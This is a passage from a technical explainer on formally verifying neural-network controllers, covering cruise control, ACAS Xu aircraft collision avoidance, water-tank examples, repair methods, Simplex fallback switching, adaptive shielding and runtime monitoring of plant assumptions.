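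Before they could check anything, Prebet and colleagues found that the supplied controllers did not match the written specification. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car, but in the simulator's configuration it lowered a target speed by 5 m/s. If the car was travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "braking" set the target to 15 m/s and the car accelerated. They therefore trained two new networks that controlled acceleration directly.

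| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the check | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Regions with violations | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found in ordinary simulated traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found when the lead car brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

They started simulations from a representative state in each region to find the crashes. The first network had been trained with simulated drivers who rarely braked hard and brakes that always delivered full power. In 1,000 further runs from states where a collision was avoidable, the lead car braked hard and the follower had only its guaranteed minimum braking. The network crashed in 996 of these runs, but it did not crash when a monitor replaced its unsafe actions.

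The second network was trained under harsher conditions, in which each of the other cars had a 15 per cent chance of starting an emergency stop at each step. It had no crashes in 1,000 random test runs with a hard-braking lead car, so an engineer who relied on those runs would have approved it. The formal check still found thousands of crashes, because it searched the whole invariant set instead of sampling a few typical starts. The larger crash counts do not show that the second network is worse than the first, because each region counts once regardless of its size and the two checks made different assumptions about the brakes and the number of cars.

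In 221 of the simulations for the second network, the car crashed even when it made an emergency stop. The simulator's step size caused these crashes, so they don't contradict the proof. They disappeared with smaller steps, but nearly all the crashes caused by the network remained.

A hand calculation shows the size of such errors. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s needs 40 m to stop. A program that uses 0.1-second steps and moves the car at its old speed in each step gets 41 m. If the program updates the speed first, it gets 39 m and can miss a real collision. The same caution applies to the cruise-control case in *Closing the Loop*, which also updates position using the old speed.

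### ACAS Xu and its networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks another aircraft, the intruder, and gives its own aircraft, the ownship, one of five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. The original system looks up the best advisory in tables, using the distance and direction to the intruder, its relative heading, both speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

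The tables take up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 networks to approximate them, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine ranges of the time to vertical conflict. Together the networks need about 3 megabytes. Each network scores every advisory, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

These networks are best known for ten input-output properties that researchers use to compare verifiers. One requires that the network not give "clear of conflict" the best score when an intruder is directly ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, and flying towards the ownship.

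The property is sensible, but satisfying it does not prevent a collision. It covers cases where both aircraft fly at 960 feet per second or more. If they are at the same altitude, the intruder comes within 500 feet of the ownship in less than 0.7 seconds, before a controller that acts once per second can change the course. Avoiding a collision depends on whether the network gave a suitable advisory ten seconds earlier and whether its later advisories were consistent with it. Passing all ten properties would not show that the networks keep the aircraft apart.

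### Following the whole encounter

The whole system must prevent near mid-air collisions. For two aircraft at the same altitude, this means they must never come within 500 feet of each other. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) checks this requirement with a reachability calculation.

The encounter begins when the intruder enters the ownship's 8,000-foot sensor range and ends when it leaves. The ownship flies at 700 feet per second and turns at 0, 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, depending on the advisory. The intruder flies straight at 600 feet per second. Because both aircraft fly at the same altitude, the controller uses only five of its 45 networks. It takes a reading every second, and its advisory takes effect one second later.

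The program represents the possible states as boxes and labels each box with the current advisory. In every one-second round, it does the following:

1. It encloses the motion of both aircraft over the second, in ten smaller steps, and checks that no enclosure touches the 500-foot circle.
2. It selects the network that belongs to the box's advisory and bounds the five scores.
3. It makes a new box for every advisory that could have the lowest score.

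Without merging, the number of boxes could multiply by five each second, so the program keeps at most five by merging the closest boxes that have the same advisory. This saves time but makes the enclosures larger. The enclosures cover every moment, so the result is stronger than that of an earlier study, which examined only separate instants.

Clavière and colleagues divided the possible starting positions and headings into 198,764 cells. If the program could not prove a cell safe, they split it into eight pieces, and split any unproven pieces once more. After about 12 days on a server with 24 processor cores, the proof covered 90.3 per cent of the starting states. Coverage was lowest, at about 75 per cent, for intruders approaching from the front left or front right.

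Some of the states in the remaining 9.7 per cent may be dangerous, but in others the enclosures may be too large, so the figure does not estimate the collision risk. The 20-second time limit leaves further states unproven, because the program counts a state as proven only if the encounter ends within that time. For example, an intruder may start directly to the right of the ownship and fly almost parallel to it, six degrees inwards. If neither aircraft turns, the intruder never comes closer than about 6,800 feet, but it needs about 69 seconds to leave the circle.

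The proven 90.3 per cent depends on the intruder holding its course and speed. An intruder that turns at 3 degrees per second is about 1,500 feet to the side of its expected position after ten seconds, three times the radius of the collision circle. The calculation also fixes both speeds and leaves out sensor error, so it covers one kind of encounter rather than the whole range of inputs the five networks may receive.

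### Vertical avoidance

Teuber and colleagues applied VerSAILLE to networks for a related system that tells a pilot to climb or descend. Here a near mid-air collision means the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Each network has 270 neurons and selects one of nine advisories. The researchers took the control envelope and the invariant set from an earlier proof about this family of systems.

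The check assumes that the intruder flies level and that the pilot follows each advisory with an acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity for ordinary advisories and a third for strengthened ones. It covers height differences of up to 8,000 feet and the period from 40 to 6 seconds before horizontal separation is lost. Each previous advisory has its own network.

| Previous advisory | Verdict | Total time | First counterexample after |
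|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 h | 2 min |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 h | 5 min |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 h | 58 min |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 h | 22 min |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 h | 83 min |
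| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 h | 32 min |

Listing every region with violations took most of the total time for the unsafe networks, which had between 5,259 and 49,428 such regions each. In one counterexample, the pilot is already climbing when the network reverses the advisory to a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute. The near collision occurs six seconds later, even though the pilot follows the advisory exactly.

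The check behind the two safe verdicts ignores clear-of-conflict advisories, as some earlier work does, so a network that always reported clear of conflict would pass. One of the ten ACAS Xu properties, about an intruder directly ahead, addresses this kind of failure, and a complete check needs to include it too. The verdicts also cover only the period up to six seconds before the conflict, so after that they depend on the pilot continuing to follow the last advisory.

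The assumption of level flight also matters. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, they found counterexamples even for the two networks that had passed.

### What the pilots may do

The vertical margins can be small. Suppose both aircraft are flying level at the same height, six seconds before they lose horizontal separation, and the ownship's pilot starts a climb, accelerating at a quarter of g to 1,500 feet per minute. After six seconds the ownship is 111 feet higher, just outside the 100-foot limit. If the pilot reacts one second late, the difference is 86 feet. If the pilot reacts at once but the intruder also climbs, at only 500 feet per minute, the difference is 61 feet.

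Designers could avoid assuming that the intruder flies level by allowing for any climb or descent it can perform. But if the intruder can climb as fast as the ownship, neither a climb nor a descent from this starting position is certain to work. The system would have to give its advisory while the aircraft still differ in height or are far enough apart to turn away. The invariant set is therefore smaller, and pilots receive more alerts in encounters that would have ended harmlessly.

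Two aircraft separate faster when they cooperate. If one climbs while the other descends, they are 100 feet apart after 3.6 seconds, compared with 5.6 seconds if only one pilot acts. A contract that relies on cooperation must assume that both aircraft carry compatible equipment, that their messages arrive and that both pilots comply. If a message is lost and both pilots climb in the same way, the aircraft remain at the same height, even though each pilot followed an advisory that would have worked if the other aircraft had flown level.

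## When the check fails, and what to guard in operation

When a verifier reports a violation or stops without an answer, the engineer has to find out why before changing anything. The tank controller is a convenient example, again with invented numbers. If both of its 0.03 weights are lowered to 0.025, its outflow becomes

$$u = 0.02 + 0.025\max(0,\,h-1) - 0.025\max(0,\,h-2.5).$$

At a level of 3 m, this network releases 0.0575 m³/s, but the action limits require at least 0.06 m³/s. If the inflow stays at its maximum of 0.06 m³/s, the level reaches 3.025 m after 20 seconds.

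### Reading a failed check

The same four steps work for most plants:

1. Replay the counterexample. Convert the inputs back to physical units, confirm that the state and the environment behaviour are within the assumptions, and run the deployed controller on the plant model. A network verifier returns only a level and an outflow, so the engineer has to supply the worst inflow. Here that is the maximum, and the replay ends at 3.025 m, so the violation is real.
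2. Look for a better action in the same state. At 3 m, any outflow from 0.06 to 0.22 m³/s is safe. If the pump can deliver 0.06, the controller is wrong. If it can deliver only 0.0575, no controller can meet the requirement at this level, and retraining is pointless.
3. If no action works, go back one interval and look again. A car at 20 m/s and 30 m from an obstacle will crash whatever it does now, but full braking five readings earlier, at 40 m, would have stopped it in time. If the search gets back to an allowed starting state without finding a safe action, the requirement is unachievable from that state. Someone then has to change the bound, the interval, the equipment or the starting region.
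4. If the replay stays within the bound under the worst environment behaviour, suspect the calculation. The enclosure may be too coarse, in which case smaller input ranges or shorter time steps may remove the alarm. The network property may also be stricter than safety requires, as it was for some readings of the crosswind car.

If the tool still has no answer after refinement, the result is unknown, and the engineer should record it that way.

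### Retraining on counterexamples

An engineer can repair the controller by adding the failing states to the training data with correct actions, but training adjusts weights that also affect the network's actions in other states. Suppose it raises the constant in the tank network from 0.02 to 0.0225. The outflow at 3 m is then exactly 0.06 m³/s, which prevents the overflow. But at 1 m the network releases 0.0225 m³/s, and with the lowest inflow the level falls to 0.975 m. The engineer therefore has to repeat the check over the whole range, not only near the old counterexample.

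The system proof does not depend on the trained weights, so it still holds after retraining. If the team also changes how it scales the inputs, the method of Daggitt and colleagues requires a new proof that the scaled property implies the one in physical units.

### Putting the specification in the loss

Training can also penalise violations directly. For the tank's lower limit, the penalty could be $\max(0,\ 0.1h - 0.24 - u)$, which is 0.0025 at 3 m. It is zero below 2.975 m, so only 1.25 per cent of the permitted levels incur a penalty. A batch of 100 random levels includes none of these about 28 per cent of the time, and then this penalty has no effect on the weights.

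Adversarial training deals with this by searching for bad inputs. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) describes it as a two-step loop that finds the worst input near a training point, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss there. For the tank, the search would move from 2.98 m towards 3 m, where the penalty is larger.

This search can still miss most violations. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers using several ways of turning a logical formula into a loss, then compared an attack with formal verification. In one task, small changes to an image of a handwritten digit must not change the predicted digit. After training with a loss based on Gödel logic, the attack found no violation for 94.7 per cent of images. The verifier proved the property for none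 of the images in its sample and left 0.4 per cent undecided, so it found violations for nearly all of them.

One likely reason is that some losses become flat once an input satisfies the formula, so the attack has no slope to follow towards a nearby violation. The loss that Flinkow and colleagues propose keeps a slope there. In a task of separating clothing from footwear, the verifier proved 87.2 per cent of cases with their loss and 31.0 per cent with the older DL2 loss, although attacks failed on at least 99 per cent of cases with either loss. These are image tasks, and the researchers describe their experiments as purely demonstrative, so the size of the gain may not carry over to controllers.

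*Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) calls a loss sound if a low value guarantees that the network meets the specification. Flinkow and colleagues have no proven limit linking their loss to the specification in this way. Cordeiro and colleagues consider a specification-based loss the weakest form of property-based training. Training with interval bounds gives stronger guarantees, but usually for a narrower range of properties.

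### Changing only the faulty actions

A local repair avoids most side effects. ReachECO, the program in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, works on controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and assign one action to each. It computes reachable sets forwards until one fails the check, then looks for other actions that allow a safe continuation. If it finds none, it goes back one interval and looks for a safe continuation one interval longer. Different repairs may need different actions in the same cell, so a solver chooses one action per cell that works for all the repairs. The forward calculation then resumes from the earliest affected step.

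The table compares repairs of cruise controllers when the programs already know from which states a collision is unavoidable.

| Repair method | Passed verification | Time | Share of actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | 2 s | 8% |
| Fine-tuning guided by the verifier BBReach | yes | 25 s | 97% |
| Fine-tuning guided by N³V | yes | 1,760 s | 48% |
| Local patch by REASSURE | not checked | 88 s | 1% |

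ReachECO and BBReach repaired the same kind of controller, so their figures are the most comparable. The other two methods started from ordinary networks, and the one REASSURE patched was already safer. N³V could not check that patch because it does not support the patched network's structure. With only the information that a collision is unsafe, ReachECO took 19 seconds but still repaired all five controllers. Fine-tuning with the same information for 200,000 more steps produced no controller that was crash-free in tests.

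In another case, a simulated car had no failures in 1,000 runs, but the reachability calculation found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed. The researchers do not know whether those cells contained rare real failures or false alarms. An engineer may reasonably make such a small repair without finding out.

If ReachECO returns a controller, the result includes the proof. It can also return "unknown", which does not mean that no repair exists. The search takes more computation as the chain of actions leading to a failure gets longer, and the published cases have only a few state variables.

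### Clipping the output or narrowing the conditions

Clipping adds a step after the network that sets any outflow below the lower action limit to that limit, and any outflow above the upper limit to the upper limit. For the failing tank controller, this changes the outflow only when the level is above 2.975 m. At 3 m, clipping raises the outflow from 0.0575 to 0.06 m³/s, and the tank does not overflow.

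This step keeps the tank safe with any network, even an untrained one. The proof has to cover the clipping code and show that the limits always leave an action the pump can deliver. The limits also have to allow for sensor error. With an error of up to 0.05 m, the smallest safe outflow at a reading of 3 m is 0.065 m³/s. Nothing after the clipping step may change the command. For example, a filter that smooths the pump's speed could lower the outflow below the safe limit.

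The limits must also come from an invariant set, or the plant could reach a state in which no action is safe.

Narrowing the operating region to levels up to 2.975 m does not fix the tank network, even though the network violates its limits only above that level. If the level starts at 2.975 m and the inflow is at its maximum, the level is 3 m at the next reading, outside the narrower region. No smaller region works either, because the network never releases more than 0.0575 m³/s, so a sustained inflow of 0.06 m³/s fills the tank from any starting level. Lowering the assumed maximum inflow to 0.0575 m³/s does make the network pass, but the engineer then needs evidence that the supply cannot exceed that rate.

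| Repair | What it guarantees | What to prove again |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on counterexamples | nothing until the new check passes | the network property over the whole region |
| Specification in the loss | nothing until the new check passes | the network property over the whole region |
| Local repair by ReachECO | the bound, from the stated starting states | nothing, unless the plant model changes |
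| Clipping | the bound, for any network | the clipping code, and that a permitted action always exists |
| Narrower region or inflow range | the bound, under the narrower conditions | the invariant set, the network property and the new assumption |

### Switching to a fallback controller

Clipping requires a formula for the action limits. Where none exists, a simpler, verified fallback controller can take over when the network outputs an unsafe action, an arrangement called a Simplex architecture. The recoverable region is the set of states from which the fallback can meet the requirement from then on.

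The switching program has to test the state predicted for the next reading, not the present one. Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s, 41 m from an obstacle, and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 40 m to stop, so it can still avoid the obstacle. If the network keeps the speed constant for another 0.1-second interval, the gap at the next reading is 39 m. If the program waits until then to switch, the car brakes fully but hits the obstacle at about 3 m/s. The program therefore has to reject the network's action at 41 m, the last reading at which the fallback can succeed.

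Verification tools often underestimate the recoverable region, which leads to unnecessary switches to the fallback. *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that enlarges the region during operation. In each cycle, the method predicts where the network's action would take the plant. If that state is outside the known region, the method tries to prove that the fallback could recover from it. If the proof succeeds, the method adds the state, and every state the fallback would reach from it, to the region. Otherwise, the fallback acts.

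They tested this on a simulated racing car that had to stay on the track and leave any kerb within two time units. The fallback steered towards the middle of the track and stopped. Computing the first region took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. After that, a switching test took about 10 milliseconds, and an additional proof took less than a second. The first lap needed many proofs. Later laps still needed about 40 each because the car never returned to exactly the same position.

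Each proof covers a box around the predicted state, and the size of the box matters:

| Box size setting | Fallback interventions | Extensions of the region |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 123 | 2,945 |
| 0.5 | 142 | 1,329 |
| 0.75 | 189 | 1,133 |
| 1.0 | 268 | 803 |

Larger boxes need fewer proofs, but more of the proofs fail and the fallback acts more often. If a proof takes longer than the control cycle allows, the fallback can act while the program finishes in the background. The results are for an idealised car whose speed can change instantly. The supervised controller was a conventional path follower, but the method treats it as a black box, so a neural network could replace it.

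In *Formal Methods for Sandboxing Controllers in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhong (2023) presents a similar design and applies it to simulated machines and a physical quadrotor. One version rejects any action that would take the state out of an invariant set. Another estimates the risk of a violation from the system's history, which suits requirements that permit some probability of failure.

### Updating the environment's limits during operation

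A guard designed for the worst case can be very restrictive. A train that must be able to stop on the steepest slope anywhere on its line has to brake early everywhere. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) starts with these worst-case limits and tightens them as measurements come in. An expert proves in advance that the guard is safe for every value the limits may take, so the train only has to insert the current numbers into a formula.

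Suppose the slope may reduce a train's braking by up to 0.4 m/s², and the brakes alone provide 1 m/s². At 20 m/s the guard must reserve 333 m for stopping. The train then takes nine independent measurements on a stretch of constant slope. Their average is 0.1 m/s², and each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. With a failure probability of $10^{-8}$, the new limit is

$$0.1 + 5.6 \times \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{9}} \approx 0.29\ \text{m/s}^2,$$

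and the stopping distance falls to about 280 m.

Any such estimate can be wrong, so the system has a safety budget, which limits the total probability of failure. When the budget runs out, the statistical updates stop, but the guard remains active. A learned policy may decide when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but only before it sees their values. Otherwise it could keep only the favourable ones and underestimate the slope. For the same reason, the system does not reuse a measurement in a later cycle.

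Feng and colleagues tested four cases in simulation. One train repeatedly crosses the same hill, and another runs on varied tracks. A robot with a lamp looks for a bridge over a river at night. An aircraft avoids an intruder that may or may not follow the collision-avoidance rules, and treats it as hostile until observations show that it complies. The table gives the average reward after training. The second train has two rows because it was tested under two combinations of track and sensor noise.

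| Case | No guard | Adaptive guard | Fixed guard | Crashes in training without a guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train, irregular track | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train, regular track | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| River crossing | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoidance | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

Neither guard allowed a crash during training or testing. The benefit is clearest in the river case, because a robot with a fixed guard never learns where the bridge is, so it cannot cross. Guarding increased computing time in training by at most 15 per cent.

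The simulated environments obeyed the guards' assumptions, so the absence of crashes doesn't show what happens when an assumption fails. The method can only tighten its limits on a quantity it treats as constant. If it learns a limit on a train's braking strength on a dry day and rain then weakens the brakes, that limit is wrong. The engineer has to model such a quantity as changing no faster than a known rate, as the method does for slopes that vary along the track, or detect the change separately.

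### Monitoring the assumptions

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, use two monitors. Before each interval, a controller monitor checks that the proof allows the chosen action. Afterwards, a model monitor checks that the plant moved as its equations permit. The proof guarantees safety only while both checks pass.

For the tank, the model monitor can estimate the average inflow from two readings $z_0$ and $z_1$ taken $t$ seconds apart, if the outflow was constant:

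$$\text{inflow} \approx u + \frac{2\,(z_1-z_0)}{t}.$$

Each reading may be wrong by 0.05 m, so an inflow estimate from two readings $t$ seconds apart may be off by $0.2/t$ m³/s, or 0.01 m³/s over 20 seconds. To avoid false alarms, the monitor must accept estimates up to 0.07. It is then certain to detect only inflows above 0.08, although the proof assumes at most 0.06. With an inflow of 0.065, the tank can exceed its limit by 5 cm in one interval without an alarm. Using readings further apart in time reduces the error but delays the alarm. A flow meter on the inlet would be a better monitor, and a wider inflow range in the proof would leave time to react.

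A second level sensor can test the assumption that the first is accurate to 0.05 m. If both are that accurate, their readings differ by at most 0.1 m, so a larger difference proves that at least one is faulty. Dirt may affect both sensors in the same way, however, so they can agree and still both be wrong.

A timer detects missed readings. An outflow of 0.05 m³/s at 2.9 m is just enough to keep the level within bounds for 20 seconds, but if the next reading is lost and the inflow is at its maximum, the level reaches 3.1 m after 40 seconds. The engineer can allow for lost readings by checking the network with a longer interval between readings. With an accurate sensor, the original controller with weights of 0.03 is safe for intervals of up to 66 seconds, so it tolerates two missed readings in a row.

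Once an assumption fails, the proof no longer covers what happens next, and the right response depends on which assumption it was:

- If the inflow is too high, the pump should run at full capacity. A pump that delivers 0.08 m³/s can cope with an inflow of 0.07, but a stuck inlet valve still calls for the overflow pipe.
- If the level sensors disagree and at least one still works, the outflow has to be safe for both readings. With readings of 2.0 and 2.3 m, the true level is between 1.95 and 2.35 m, and any outflow up to 0.115 m³/s is safe for the next 20 seconds.
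- If readings stop altogether, the fallback must not depend on the missing sensor. A simple float switch that starts the pump at a high level would do.

The network may take over again once the assumption holds and the state is back in the invariant set, because the induction can restart from there. In Fulton and Platzer's algorithm, the learning program may instead try any action after a model violation, since the approved actions rest on a model that no longer fits. Their experiments with this are preliminary and simulated. On a real plant, a fallback designed for the fault is usually safer than trying arbitrary actions.

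### If there is a guard, why verify the network?

The objection is largely right about the bound alone. If clipping or a fallback is correct, the tank stays within its limits whatever the network does, so an engineer with little time should verify the guard first. In the highway study by Prebet and colleagues, a monitor prevented every crash in conditions where driving with the network alone nearly always ended in one.

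But a guard only replaces bad actions with safe ones, and if a plant runs on its fallback most of the time, the network adds little. The fallback may also cause harm, for instance when a car brakes hard in front of another. Checking the network shows where the guard will act, which for the failing tank controller is only the top 2.5 cm. If the check showed that a drug-dosing network proposes overdoses across half its range, that would be a reason to reject the network.

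A verified network also protects the plant if the guard's software fails. This protection is partial because the network check and the guard often share the same plant model, sensor and assumed disturbance range. An error in anything they share makes both unreliable, so a separate safeguard such as the overflow pipe adds more protection than a second proof with the same assumptions.

### Evidence to ask for

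An assessor who has to approve a learned controller needs more than a certificate with the word "verified". A reasonable request would include:

- the requirement with all its numbers, including the sampling interval, and the source of each disturbance limit;
- the system proof with its invariant set, and a deliberately bad controller that fails the same check;
- the verifier's name, version and settings, its verdict for every part of the operating region, and a list of the parts it left undecided;
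- a log of failed checks with each counterexample, its diagnosis, the repair, and the full check that followed the last change to the network;
- evidence that the plant runs the verified network file with the verified scaling, and that no later step changes the output;
- for the guard, the proof of the fallback, the longest time a switch can take, and tests with faulty sensors, lost readings and excessive disturbances;
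- operating records of every intervention and every broken assumption, with the action taken.

The assessor can also pick one counterexample from the log and ask the team to replay it on both the old and repaired controllers.
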